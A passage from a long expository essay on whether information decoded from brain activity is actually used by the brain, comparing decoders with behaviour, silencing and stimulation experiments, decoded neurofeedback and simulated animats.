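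But Ritchie and colleagues collect examples of prominent researchers who seem to have relied on the dictum. In 2013, Kriegeskorte and Kievit counted a property as "explicitly represented" if a linear combination of neural activities could read it out. Hung and colleagues (2005) decoded the identity and category of objects from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex about an eighth of a second after the objects appeared, and presented their approach as a way to characterise the information a cortical area represents. Some of these researchers may have meant "represent" in a weaker sense. Hu and colleagues still use the word for any decodable information, which they distinguish from information that is "computationally implicated". In that sense of the word, the dictum is nearly trivial and supports no conclusion about use.

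Many decoding experiments don't need the dictum. Ritchie and colleagues describe one in which Williams and colleagues (2008) showed people objects away from the centre of gaze and decoded the objects' shape from the part of V1 that normally responds to the centre. Williams and colleagues took this as evidence that other areas send signals back to V1. Their conclusion was about where the information came from, so it didn't require any later area to use it.

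Successful decoding can be weak evidence that a region uses the information. Its strength depends on how often classifiers also succeed in regions that don't use it. Suppose a classifier would succeed in 90% of the regions that use a category and 60% of those that don't. If a region initially had a 30% chance of using the category, a successful test would raise that chance to only 39%. If classifiers succeeded in just 5% of the regions that don't use the category, the same result would raise it to 89%.

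These percentages are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But there is some reason to think classifiers succeed very widely. *What Decoding Can't Do*, by the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf, cites an experiment that decoded reinforcement, such as whether someone had won or lost, from 30% of all voxels, spread across nearly every major division of the brain. Reinforcement may matter almost everywhere in the brain. If it doesn't, many of those successes came from regions that play no part in processing it.

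Other findings can make a decoding score more persuasive as evidence that the brain uses the information. If anatomy shows that a region sends signals to the areas that control a response, and damage to the region impairs that response, decoding helps narrow down what the region might contribute. Ritchie and colleagues say they are not pessimists about decoding, and recommend combining it with psychological models that predict behaviour from the structure of the activity.

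### Predicting and explaining

Weiskopf distinguishes two ways researchers infer a mental process from brain activity. In a *predictive* inference, they conclude that the activity is a reliable sign of the process, as a biomarker can be of a disease without causing it. In a *functional* inference, they conclude that the activity helps carry out the process. He argues that researchers in many decoding studies draw the functional conclusion from evidence for the predictive one.

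His main objection is that classifiers aren't designed to track causes. A classifier learns which patterns go with which labels, and it works just as well if the labels describe a cause of the activity, an effect of it or something that shares a cause with it. In the two-unit model, a classifier can't learn that the button depends on a and not on b, because both have the same relation to the pictures. More trials of the same kind would make its estimates more precise but wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

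This objection applies to the inference that the brain uses the information a classifier decodes, and for some purposes researchers don't need that inference. De-Wit and colleagues mention attempts to use fMRI to find out whether a patient in a coma is still conscious. The doctor is the intended receiver in that case, and a reliable sign of consciousness would be valuable even if no other part of the patient's brain responded to it.

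## Testing use by comparing the decoder with behaviour

If a volunteer uses the activity in some brain region to tell faces from houses, she should be slower or make more mistakes when that activity is weak or misleading. An experimenter can check this without intervening in the brain, by testing whether the classifier does worse on the trials where she was slow or wrong.

The check works perfectly in the two-unit model, where the units' errors are independent. A classifier that reads unit a, which controls the button, fails exactly when the volunteer does. One that reads unit b does no worse on the trials she gets wrong than on those she gets right.

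### When the volunteer makes a mistake

Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) reported an early test of this kind in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance*. Volunteers in a scanner categorised objects by shape, and the researchers compared activity patterns from correct trials with patterns from mistakes. Both the retinotopic cortex (early visual areas laid out as maps of the visual field) and the lateral occipital complex (a later region that responds to objects) carried information about the shape category. The lateral occipital complex was the only one of the two where this information depended on whether the volunteer answered correctly. Patterns there distinguished the stimuli only when the volunteer categorised them successfully, according to *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* (Haushofer,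 Livingstone and Kanwisher, 2008).

This is better evidence than decoding alone that the brain uses the lateral occipital patterns, but it is much weaker evidence that the brain doesn't use the early ones. Suppose an early area represents the category correctly on 99% of trials, and a later area copies the result but reverses it at random 10% of the time. The volunteer's answer depends entirely on the early area, and she is wrong on about 11% of trials. But most of her mistakes arise in the copying, so a classifier trained on the early area would be right on 92% of the trials she got wrong and 99.9% of the trials she got right. An experimenter with few mistakes to analyse could easily miss the difference.

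The shortage of mistakes causes another problem, because classifiers tend to do worse with less training data. If a volunteer gets 400 trials right and 50 wrong, a classifier trained on the correct trials could be more accurate than one trained on the incorrect trials just because it had more data. Fakche, Hickey and Jensen (2024), in *Fast Feature- and Category-Related Parafoveal Previewing Support Free Visual Exploration*, dealt with this by drawing random subsets of trials so that each volunteer contributed equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.

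The regions that track performance also depend on what the experimenter measures. Williams and colleagues found the link to performance in the rear part of the lateral occipital complex but not the front. Haushofer and colleagues found the reverse when they compared patterns with how similar the shapes looked to people. They suggest that the two parts may handle different things, since their own shapes differed subtly while the earlier ones belonged to very distinct categories. *Neural Determinants of Task Performance during Feature-Based Attention in Human Cortex* found that patterns in occipital, frontal and parietal areas varied with performance in a task that required attention to one direction of motion.

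When a task has several possible answers, an experimenter can also use mistakes to try to decode what the subject saw separately from what it chose. Loggia, Feibes and colleagues (2025), in *The representation of object concepts across the brain*, did this with two macaques that had spent years learning which colour went with which shape. In the scanner, a monkey saw a colour or a shape for nine seconds, then four options for the matching feature, and chose one by looking at it. The researchers collected 13,952 trials over nearly 100 hours of scanning. They analysed only scans from before the options appeared, and the position of the right answer was unpredictable, so the classifier couldn't succeed by detecting a planned eye movement.

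Suppose a monkey has learned that blue goes with a star, but after seeing blue it picks a triangle. On such trials, the classifier could still decode blue throughout the visual cortex and the inferior temporal cortex. It decoded the upcoming choice of the triangle best from the prefrontal cortex, and most strongly from one spot in its upper part, although the front of the inferior temporal cortex and the temporal pole carried information about the learned pairs of colours and shapes. Loggia and colleagues conclude that the upper prefrontal spot reads out the learned pair to reach a final decision.

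The timing strengthens the case, because activity that precedes the options can't be a reaction to them. It could still reflect a decision made elsewhere in the brain. The signal in the visual cortex was intact on error trials, which suggests that the mistakes happened later. It can't mean that the monkeys ignored what they saw, because they usually chose correctly and could only have learned the cue through their eyes.

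### Decoders that do better than their subjects

A more extreme comparison uses stimuli that the volunteer can't report. Haynes and Rees (2005), in *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli from activity in human primary visual cortex*, showed four volunteers a ring of dashed lines tilted 45° left or right. The lines appeared for 17 milliseconds at a time between much longer flashes of a bright mask, and the cycle repeated for 15 seconds. The volunteers knew how the masking worked and tried to identify the tilt, but they were right only 50.3% of the time.

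A linear classifier that used 100 voxels from V1 identified the hidden tilt correctly about 57% of the time from a single scan, and it beat chance for every volunteer. In a separate experiment with visible stripes, accuracy was about 80%. The classifier couldn't reliably decode the hidden tilt from V2 or V3, though Haynes and Rees warn that these areas differ from V1 in size and structure and may still have responded weakly.

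The volunteers gave 360 answers, 90 each, and were right 50.3% of the time, so the 95% interval for their true accuracy runs from about 45% to 55%. They may have had a slight ability to see the tilt, but probably not enough to match the classifier's 57%. The comparison favoured the volunteers, who had the whole 15 seconds, while the classifier had only one of the ten scans that the researchers used from each trial.

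Haynes and Rees conclude that V1 can represent information about orientation that people can't use for a simple discrimination. This doesn't show whether the brain uses that information for anything else. They cite experiments in which stripes too fine for people to see produced aftereffects that depended on the stripes' orientation. If V1 activity causes those aftereffects, the brain does use information about invisible stripes, though not for the discrimination. Comparing a decoder with behaviour can therefore only test whether the brain uses the information for the behaviour that was measured.

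Stringer and colleagues (2021), in *High-precision coding in visual cortex*, found a far larger gap in mice. From recordings of up to 50,000 neurons at once, a decoder could reliably detect differences in orientation as small as 0.35° in V1 and 0.37° in higher visual areas. Behavioural thresholds reported for mice are almost 100 times larger. Neither the choice of stimuli nor the mice's alertness explained the gap, and variability in V1 did not account for the mice's variable choices in a discrimination task. Stringer and colleagues argue that later areas, rather than noise in the visual cortex, limit what mice can discriminate.

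The result suggests that mice don't use most of the precision in the orientation signals from their visual cortex, though they presumably use the signals for something. Practice may be part of the reason, since the decoder was trained on labelled examples solely to estimate orientation, and a mouse has seldom needed to tell apart lines that differ by a third of a degree.

With faint or very brief stimuli, V1 may limit how well an animal performs. Sriram, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, found that mice needed less than 100 milliseconds to reach their best performance at telling orientations apart. When the stimuli were barely perceptible, V1 neurons responded so rarely and unreliably that no single neuron reliably indicated orientation, though combining neurons quickly helped. V1 apparently carries barely enough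 detail for the task under these conditions, although it can carry far more than a mouse uses when the image is clear.

### Distance from the boundary

Sorting trials into right and wrong ignores differences among the correct ones. Reaction times reveal some of these differences, and an experimenter can compare them with how far each pattern lies from a linear classifier's boundary:

d = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖,

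where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, √(w₁² + w₂² + …). In the two-voxel example, the weights were (2, −2) and b was 0, so ‖w‖ is √8, or about 2.83. The pattern (2.6, 2.1) lies 1 / 2.83 = 0.35 from the boundary, and (6, 0) lies 12 / 2.83 = 4.24 from it.

The *distance-to-boundary* method, which Ritchie and Carlson proposed in 2016, treats the distance d between a brain pattern and the classifier's boundary as the strength of the evidence for the decision. In a simple model, evidence accumulates at a rate proportional to d until it reaches a fixed threshold. The reaction time is then t₀ + k/d, where k is a constant and t₀ covers the time for seeing the picture and moving the finger. Doubling the distance halves the decision time, k/d. Real decisions are noisier, but the method relies only on the general prediction that people respond faster to pictures whose patterns lie further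 from the boundary. There is no particular reason to expect this if the brain's own boundary is nothing like the classifier's.

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, applied the method across the brain with searchlights. They used scans from two groups of 15 volunteers. One group saw 92 objects on a plain background and the other saw 118 objects in natural scenes, both while doing an unrelated task at the centre of the screen. The reaction times came from different people, recruited online, who sorted the same pictures as quickly as they could. Fifty people did each sorting task, and the researchers took the median time for each picture.

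At every location, the researchers trained a classifier and measured its accuracy. They then correlated the pictures' distances from the classifier's boundary with reaction times to the pictures, separately for each side of the boundary. The numbers of voxels that passed the significance test were as follows.

| Distinction | Category decodable | Distance predicts reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, plain backgrounds | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
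| Animate or inanimate, natural scenes | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for face, 0 for body |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for either |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 0 for food, 154 for not food |

The classifiers could not reliably separate natural objects from artificial ones, or tools or vehicles from everything else.

Animacy was decodable all along the ventral visual stream, which runs from V1 toward the front of the temporal lobe. The share of voxels whose distances predicted reaction times was small in the early areas and grew toward the later ones. The share fell along the dorsal stream, which runs up into the parietal lobe. Parts of the prefrontal cortex also carried decodable information about animacy, but Grootswagers and colleagues found no sign there of a link to reaction times.

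The voxels without a link to reaction times may still hold information that the brain uses. A test on reaction times has much less data than a decoding test. The natural scenes included only 27 animate objects, so each correlation for that category used only 27 points. The brain might also combine activity over a larger area than one searchlight covers, or use the information for some other task. For these reasons, Grootswagers and colleagues draw conclusions only from the correlations they found.

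The zeros for inanimate objects are odder. People may look for signs of an animal and answer "inanimate" if they find none in time, so an inanimate object's distance from the boundary wouldn't affect their reaction time. The face and body task tested this idea, because neither category is simply the absence of the other. Distance still predicted reaction times only for faces. People may have treated the task as "face or not", but the result makes it harder to assume that the brain decides between two categories using the same boundary as the classifier.

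Because the reaction times came from other people, the method compares pictures rather than trials. Noise in one volunteer's V1 during a single viewing of a spider can't have affected how quickly someone else classified the spider at home. One advantage is that a region's activity can't correlate with reaction time merely because the volunteer in the scanner was taking longer. But anything that makes a picture easy for people in general can produce the correlation. A large, colourful or typical animal might be quick to recognise and also produce a distinctive pattern in many areas, including some that play no part in the decision.

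Grootswagers and colleagues say that a correlation shows only that the information is in a suitable format for the brain to use. The preprint was titled *Finding decodable information that is read out in behaviour*, and the published version weakened "is" to "can be". In a thesis, Grootswagers (2022) also reports that distance predicted both accuracy and measures of decision time from a standard model of decision making. This makes a chance relationship with reaction time less likely, but all of these measures would improve together if a picture were easy.

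### Intersection information

Comparing errors, accuracies and reaction times gives results in different units. Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proposed a single quantity, *intersection information*, which is the part of the stimulus information in neural activity that also informs the animal's choice. Pica and colleagues (2017) defined it in bits.

Let C be the category, S the brain state and B the behaviour, such as which button the volunteer presses. Intersection information is the smaller of two amounts of *shared information*. The first, SI(C: {S; B}), is the information about the category available from either the brain state or the behaviour alone. The second, SI(B: {S; C}), is the information about the behaviour available from either the brain state or the category alone.

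Shared information is usually complicated to calculate, but it is easy when C, S and B each have two equally common values and errors are equally likely in both directions. In that case, the less reliable of two sources is equivalent to a noisy copy of the more reliable one, so all its information is shared. The intersection information is then the smallest of the three mutual informations I(C; S), I(S; B) and I(C; B).

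In the two-unit model, unit a and the button press each carry 0.53 bits about the category, and unit a carries 1 bit about the button press. The smallest of these values is 0.53 bits, so all of unit a's information about the category counts as intersection information, as it should.

Intersection information is also correctly zero, or close to it, for some kinds of unused information. Suppose a volunteer sees red or blue stripes that tilt left or right, and presses a button to report only the colour. If all four combinations are equally common, a unit that perfectly follows the tilt carries 1 bit about the stimulus but nothing about the button press, so its intersection information is zero. In the experiment with masked lines, the volunteers' answers carried almost no information about the tilt, so the intersection information for those answers must also be close to zero, however much information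 about the tilt V1 contained.

Unit b carries 0.53 bits about the category and agrees with the button press on 82% of trials, which corresponds to 1 − H(0.82) = 0.32 bits. Its intersection information is therefore 0.32 bits, even though it has no effect on anything the volunteer does. This happens because the definition requires only overlapping information, and any two reasonably reliable signals about the same picture will share some.

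An experimenter can remove this false positive by looking at one category at a time, since unit b doesn't help predict which faces the volunteer will get wrong. But this works only because the two units' errors are independent.

### Shared noise

Neurons in a real brain often share inputs, so one disturbance can affect many of them at once. Suppose units a and b both copy an earlier stage that gets the category wrong on one trial in twelve, and each makes an independent copying error on one trial in fifty. Each unit is still right 90% of the time, and the button still depends only on a.

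The two units now usually fail together. They are both wrong on 8% of trials, where independent errors would have made it 1%.

| Unit b | Independent errors | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the volunteer is right | 90% | 98% |
| Right when the volunteer is wrong | 90% | 20% |
| Agreement with the button press | 82% | 96% |
| Intersection information | 0.32 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Effect on the button press | None | None |

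With shared noise, unit b passes every test in this section. A classifier that reads b does far worse on the volunteer's mistakes than on her correct answers, the pattern Williams and colleagues found in the lateral occipital complex. Unit b's intersection information is as high as unit a's. Restricting the analysis to faces no longer helps, because b still predicts which faces she will get wrong.

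Noise can also arise without a shared input. If a volunteer is drowsy or looks away for a moment, signals about the picture may get worse all over her visual system, and she is more likely to press the wrong button. Feedback from the decision could also change activity in a sensory region, which would then predict the choice because the choice caused it.

Recording both units and testing whether b adds anything to a can mislead if one recording is noisier than the other. In the model, a alone determines the button press, so b adds nothing when a is recorded perfectly. But suppose the recording of a gives the wrong value on 10% of trials, while the recording of b is clean. The recorded a then agrees with the button press on 90% of trials and b agrees on 96%. Unit b would look like the better explanation of the volunteer's behaviour even though it has no influence on it, and the experimenter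 would have no warning unless she knew how noisy each recording was.

Under the heading "Predicting behaviour is not enough", Ritchie and colleagues reject the reply that a decoder can justify claims about representation if it also predicts behaviour. De-Wit and colleagues accept that a match with behaviour should raise confidence that the brain uses a signal. But they point out that V1 sends its output mainly to a few other visual areas and very probably not to the motor cortex that moves the finger, so matching V1 activity to button presses doesn't show that any area receiving V1's output responds to that activity. They find more careful wording in some of the founding work on neurons and perceptual decisions, where Newsome, Britten and Movshon wrote of the neural "correlates" of a decision rather than its representation.

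## Testing use by intervening in brains

When units a and b share noise, recordings make it look as though b controls the volunteer's button presses, but reversing b would show that it doesn't. Nobody can reverse a chosen signal that precisely in a living brain, but researchers can silence regions, stimulate neurons and train people to produce particular patterns of activity.

### What recordings alone can establish

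In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal conclusions recordings alone can support. They count one variable as a cause of another if intervening to set the first would change the distribution of the second. For each feature of the brain state, such as the activity of one voxel, they ask whether it varies with the experimental condition when considered by itself, and whether it improves a decoder that already has all the other features. The causal conclusions that follow depend on whether the condition is a stimulus or a response.

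| What the recordings show about a feature | The condition is a stimulus that the experimenter assigns | The condition is a response that follows the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Varies with the condition by itself | Effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| Does not vary with it by itself | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Improves the decoder | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Does not improve the decoder | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
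| Varies by itself but does not improve the decoder | Effect only by way of other features | Not a direct cause |

If an experimenter shows pictures of faces and houses in random order, nothing in the brain can have influenced the order, and no third factor can have influenced both the order and the brain. Any feature of the brain that varies with the picture must therefore be an effect of it, so if a classifier can decode the picture from a region, the picture affected something there.

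Successfully decoding a picture from brain activity doesn't show that the picture affected every feature the classifier relies on, since some features may only help the classifier cancel noise. Conversely, if one brain area sends a noisy copy of its signal to a second, a classifier that already uses the first area may gain nothing from the second, even though the picture affects both.

Responses are harder to interpret because the experimenter can't assign them at random. If activity predicts a later button press, it may have caused the press, or something else may have caused both, as the earlier stage did for units a and b. None of the entries for responses identifies a cause, but to say that the brain uses a signal for behaviour is to say that the signal is a cause of the behaviour. Weichwald and colleagues note that researchers could draw this conclusion by assuming there are no hidden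 common causes, but call that assumption rather strong.

With enough data, recordings can at least rule out some causes. This assumes that dependence between variables doesn't cancel out or appear only when variables are considered in combination, as it does in the exclusive-or code.

Weichwald and colleagues tried the rules on EEG from eighteen men instructed to either rest or plan a reach. They found evidence that the instruction directly affected rhythms of 8 to 14 Hz over sensorimotor or visual areas, and that it affected higher areas such as the anterior cingulate cortex only through other cortical activity. "Directly" here means only that no other recorded feature came in between. Because the result is about how the instruction affected the brain, it does not show which of this activity the reach depended on.

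### Choices decoded across the mouse brain

Researchers can now look for decodable information in most of a mouse's brain during a single task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the International Brain Laboratory's recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. The mice were right on about 81% of trials. The researchers inserted 699 thin probes into 279 brain areas and analysed the 201 regions where they had isolated enough single neurons.

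They could decode which side the patch was on from activity in the first 100 milliseconds after it appeared, in many regions, including some in the hindbrain. They could decode the coming choice in even more regions from activity in the last 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved. They could decode the wheel's speed in 163 of the 201 regions, and whether the mouse had just received a reward in nearly all of them.

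These decoders did not separate the variables. The side of the patch and the mouse's choice usually agreed, so a decoder could have predicted one from signals for the other. When the researchers compared trials that differed in only one variable, about 0.5% of neurons responded to the side of the patch and about 4% to the upcoming choice. The choice signals were strongest in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum.

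Even a perfectly controlled choice signal might be a copy of a movement command that other regions receive after the decision. Meshulam and colleagues say they can't determine from their data whether the different systems make specific contributions to forming and carrying out the decision.

Information about a task can also be present in a sensory area that the task seems not to need. Zhang and Zador (2023), in *Neurons in the primary visual cortex of freely moving rats*, decoded visual and non-visual features of a task from groups of 5 to 40 units in V1. They could still decode some features in rats that had learned to watch a visual stimulus passively and then make a decision about a sound.

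### Which parts of the cortex the mouse needs

Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues combined decoding with silencing in a similar task in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* (2021). Striped patches could appear on both sides, and the mouse had to turn the wheel to move the higher-contrast patch to the centre. If there were no patches, it had to hold the wheel still.

The researchers first imaged activity across the upper surface of the cortex. They could use activity in the visual cortex and in a frontal area called MOs to decode whether a patch was present. They could use activity in most of the imaged areas to decode whether the mouse was about to move, and this signal was strongest in the primary motor and somatosensory cortex. They couldn't decode from the images whether the mouse would turn the wheel left or right.

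They then silenced 52 sites, one at a time, with a laser that activated inhibitory neurons. When the two patches had equal contrast, silencing the visual cortex on one side of the brain shifted choices away from the patch on the opposite side by 35%. Silencing MOs shifted them by 22%. Across the cortex, silencing biased choices more at sites whose activity better indicated the presence of a patch.

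Movement showed no such relationship. Silencing the primary motor or somatosensory cortex didn't change how often the mice moved, even at nearly three times the original laser power, though silencing the motor cortex reduced the wheel's peak speed by about 21%. Ranking areas by how well they indicated the patch would have picked out those involved in deciding whether to move, whereas ranking them by how well they predicted movement would have wrongly put the motor cortex near the top.

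The timing also supports the conclusion that the mice used the visual information. Brief laser pulses impaired performance if they reached the visual cortex within 130 milliseconds after the patches appeared, or MOs within 174 milliseconds. These limits matched when the patch was most decodable in each area, and both came well before the mice typically responded, at 273 milliseconds.

Zatka-Haas and colleagues also proposed a readout. In their model, the evidence for choosing the right-hand patch is

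Z_R = α_R + v_c V_L + v_i V_R + m_c M_L + m_i M_R,

where V and M are activity in the visual cortex and MOs, and the subscripts L and R indicate the hemisphere. The evidence for the left-hand patch, Z_L, has the same form with the hemispheres exchanged. The weights v_c and m_c apply to the hemisphere opposite the patch, and v_i and m_i to the one on the same side. The more Z_R or Z_L rises, the more likely the mouse is to make that choice rather than hold still.

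The researchers fitted the weights to the imaging data without using any silencing results. The fitted v_c was positive and v_i negative, so activity in the left visual cortex favoured the right-hand patch and counted against the left-hand one. Both weights for MOs were positive. When a patch appears only on the right, setting V_L to zero therefore lowers Z_R and raises Z_L, so the mouse should turn the wheel the wrong way more often. Setting M_L to zero lowers both Z_R and Z_L, so the mouse should fail to respond more often but not turn the wrong way more often. A further silencing experiment gave results similar to these predictions.

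This is much better evidence of use than a drop in performance alone, because the model used what the activity indicated about the patches to predict which mistakes the mice would make. Zatka-Haas and colleagues are more cautious about the areas where silencing had little effect. They silenced one site at a time, so other areas might have compensated, or the signal to move might be spread too widely for a local disruption to matter.

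### Area LIP and compensation

The same doubt affects a well-known result in monkeys. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually change their firing as a monkey watches moving dots and decides which way they are going. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from LIP and from the motion area MT. Activity in LIP looked like a running total of the evidence, and its fluctuations correlated strongly with the monkeys' choices. But silencing LIP barely affected the decisions, while silencing MT impaired them.

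LIP activity passes the tests that compare a decoder with behaviour, so the result is a strong reason not to treat those tests as proof of use. It is weaker evidence that monkeys never use LIP for such decisions. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* describes experiments with four monkeys. Two judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. Silencing LIP did impair their decisions, but the monkeys compensated on both a faster and a slower time scale. If compensation is fast enough, averaging over a whole session could show almost no effect of silencing an area that normally contributes.

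The result of an intervention can also depend on the animal's task. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* describes an experiment in which two monkeys chose freely between two equally rewarded targets, either by looking or by reaching. The effects of silencing part of LIP depended largely on which kind of movement they used. An animal that doesn't need an area to judge motion may therefore still use that area's activity in other choices.

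Disabling two areas together gives the clearest evidence that one can compensate for the other. As *Methods matter* explains, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, both connect directly to the circuits that move the eyes. Permanently removing either one impairs a monkey's rapid eye movements only for a while, but removing both impairs them lastingly. Testing each area separately could therefore suggest that the monkey needs neither. Similarly, when one hemisphere of a mouse's premotor cortex is briefly silenced, the other can restore its movement plan.

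Testing every combination of regions isn't feasible, because 201 regions form 20,100 pairs and a function might have three or more backups. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, warn that causal experiments can be hard to interpret when a function is distributed over a large network.

### What else silencing removes

Silencing can also make a region look necessary when the brain doesn't use the information in it. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, compared sudden and permanent manipulations in rats and songbirds. According to Hu and colleagues, suddenly silencing a song region in zebra finches disrupted singing at once, but after permanent damage to the region the birds recovered. The explanation is that sudden silencing disturbs connected circuits, which can adjust to the region's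 loss if they have time.

This could happen with the later neuron described earlier, which adds the responses of two other neurons and gets 4 for both faces and houses, even though the two patterns differ. It also receives 2 for a face and 0 for a house by another route, and it fires if the total is at least 5.

| Condition | Total for a face | Total for a house | Threshold | Later neuron fires for |
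|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 4 | 5 | Faces only |
| First two neurons silenced | 2 | 0 | 5 | Neither |
| Silenced, after the threshold adapts | 2 | 0 | 1 | Faces only |
| Face and house patterns exchanged | 6 | 4 | 5 | Faces only |

The later neuron needs only the first two neurons' constant total of 4. Silencing those two neurons removes that total, so performance collapses, and an experimenter who had decoded the category from them might wrongly conclude that the later neuron had been using the decoded information. Exchanging the two patterns would give the right answer, because it changes what the activity indicates about the picture but keeps the total at 4. Researchers can approximate such an exchange in artificial networks, but in a brain they would need to control the right neurons separately on every trial.

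Recovery after permanent damage is ambiguous as well. The threshold in the example adapted to the loss of an input that carried no useful information, but a brain might also learn to do the task in a new way. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that permanently muting many inhibitory neurons in a songbird's premotor circuit disrupted its song for 30 to 90 days. The song eventually became very similar to the original, although some of the circuit's activity remained abnormal. A recovered bird may therefore produce its song somewhat differently, and its recovery doesn't prove that the damaged part had been unnecessary. Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, reports a similar view from Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light. He says that any one manipulation may give an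 incomplete picture because the brain operates on several time scales.

Experimenters can reduce the ambiguity by silencing a small area and predicting a specific error. In *Coexistence of state, choice, and sensory integration coding in barrel cortex LII/III*, Gardères, Le Gal and colleagues (2024) trained mice to compare the frequencies of vibrations applied to two neighbouring whiskers. They then silenced single columns of the somatosensory cortex, and the mice's judgements shifted as predicted. A general disturbance could easily make mice worse at the task, but would be less likely to shift their judgements in the predicted way.

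Reaction times can help identify what a region contributes. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, researchers silenced part of the superior colliculus on one side of a monkey's brain and fitted a model of evidence accumulation to the monkey's choices and reaction times. The amount of evidence needed for choices toward the affected part of the visual field rose by 31.9%. This suggests that the region helps end the decision, but not that it supplies the evidence.

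### Stimulating chosen neurons

Researchers can activate neurons to test whether a signal can change behaviour, or silence them to test whether the behaviour needs that signal. In fruit flies, activating small groups of genetically identified neurons can make the animal fight, court or lay eggs, according to *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain*. The paper also notes that activity during movement is often far more extensive than the movement requires. A decoder could therefore succeed in many parts of the brain where adding activity would not affect the movement.

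Making a fly fight by stimulating neurons shows that those neurons can affect behaviour, but not that they carry information about an environmental category. To show that, the effect has to match the category. If stimulating neurons that prefer faces made a monkey more likely to report a face in a noisy picture, and stimulating neurons that prefer houses made it less likely to, a general disturbance could not easily explain the results. According to Hu and colleagues, lesion, silencing and stimulation experiments have established that face-selective neurons are causally involved in perceiving faces, but leave open what those neurons compute.

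Stimulation that has no effect is hard to interpret. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* describes an experiment on nerve fibres that run from the brain region NIf to HVC, a region that controls song. In anaesthetised birds, stimulating the fibres with light changed the firing of HVC neurons. The researchers then stimulated the fibres for 200 milliseconds at a time while four birds sang. The stimulated parts of the song were about as accurate as the same parts without stimulation (p = 0.40).

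The result suggests that the song can withstand some extra input to HVC. But the input may have affected HVC less in singing birds than in anaesthetised ones, and four birds are too few to rule out a small change in the song. The light also didn't reproduce the fibres' normal pattern of signals. If the later circuit responds to only a few combinations of activity, most arbitrary stimulation will have little effect on it, so the song could stay the same even if the circuit uses the normal pattern.

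### Decoded neurofeedback

In people, researchers can use the decoder to guide an intervention. *Conducting decoded neurofeedback studies* (Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Researchers train a decoder on a volunteer's fMRI patterns. In later sessions, they ask her to change her brain activity in whatever way earns the most money, without telling her what the target category is. After each attempt, she sees a disc whose size shows the probability the decoder assigns to the target category, and a larger disc means a larger reward. A session usually has about ten runs of 16 trials, and experiments have used between three and ten sessions.

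Shibata and colleagues (2011) used this method with ten people. The target was the V1 pattern for stripes of one orientation, and no stripes appeared on the screen during the training. Afterwards the volunteers showed perceptual learning specific to that orientation. They hadn't known the purpose of the training, so they probably hadn't just practised imagining the right stripes. In a later experiment, Shibata and colleagues (2016) had volunteers look at neutral faces and rewarded brain patterns associated with either liking or disliking a face. The volunteers came to like the neutral faces more in the first case and less in the second. Effort or reward alone would not easily explain these opposite effects.

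Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues consider such results strong evidence of a causal link between the targeted representation and the behaviour. They point out that in the orientation experiment, little information reached regions outside the targeted area. The experimenters rewarded the V1 pattern rather than imposing it, so the volunteer's brain produced it by some unknown process, which might also have improved her perception by a route that bypassed V1. Finding little information elsewhere makes this less likely, but fMRI can miss information that single neurons carry, as it missed the identity of faces in macaques.

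The reward also depends on the decoder's output, and a volunteer could raise that output without reproducing the activity that real stripes evoke. A linear classifier gives the same output for many different patterns, and in V1 it may respond to coarse differences across the visual field as well as to orientation-selective neurons. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is not fully understood. Volunteers might learn to produce the target pattern more strongly or to associate it with reward. Even if training did have one of these effects, that would not show that the brain relies on the decoded pattern whenever someone judges the tilt of a line.

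## Simulated agents whose brains are fully known

When researchers silence part of a living brain, they can't be sure what else they have changed. In a simulated agent with at most eight elements, an experimenter can check directly whether the information a classifier finds has any effect.

### Catching small blocks and avoiding large ones

An *animat* is a simulated organism with a small evolved network for a brain. The animats that Albantakis discusses move along the bottom row of a grid 16 units wide and 36 high. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right, and the animat can move one unit per time step. It has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3.

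The animat's brain has up to two sensors, four hidden elements and two motors, each either on or off. A sensor is on when a block is somewhere above it. Each hidden element and motor follows a fixed logical rule, and the animat's genome encodes these rules and the connections between elements.

*Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) describes the original experiment. Each run began with 100 animats whose brains had no connections. The program tested every animat on 128 falling blocks, then filled the next generation with mutated copies, mostly of the better performers. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 runs had produced animats that never made a mistake.

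The sensors are at the two ends of a body three units wide, so only a large block can cover both at once. An animat can therefore sometimes tell a block's size from a single reading. To tell which way a block is moving, it has to combine readings from at least two moments, so something in its brain must carry information about the past. The best animats with one hidden element got 92.2% of the blocks right, and a perfect score required at least two hidden elements.

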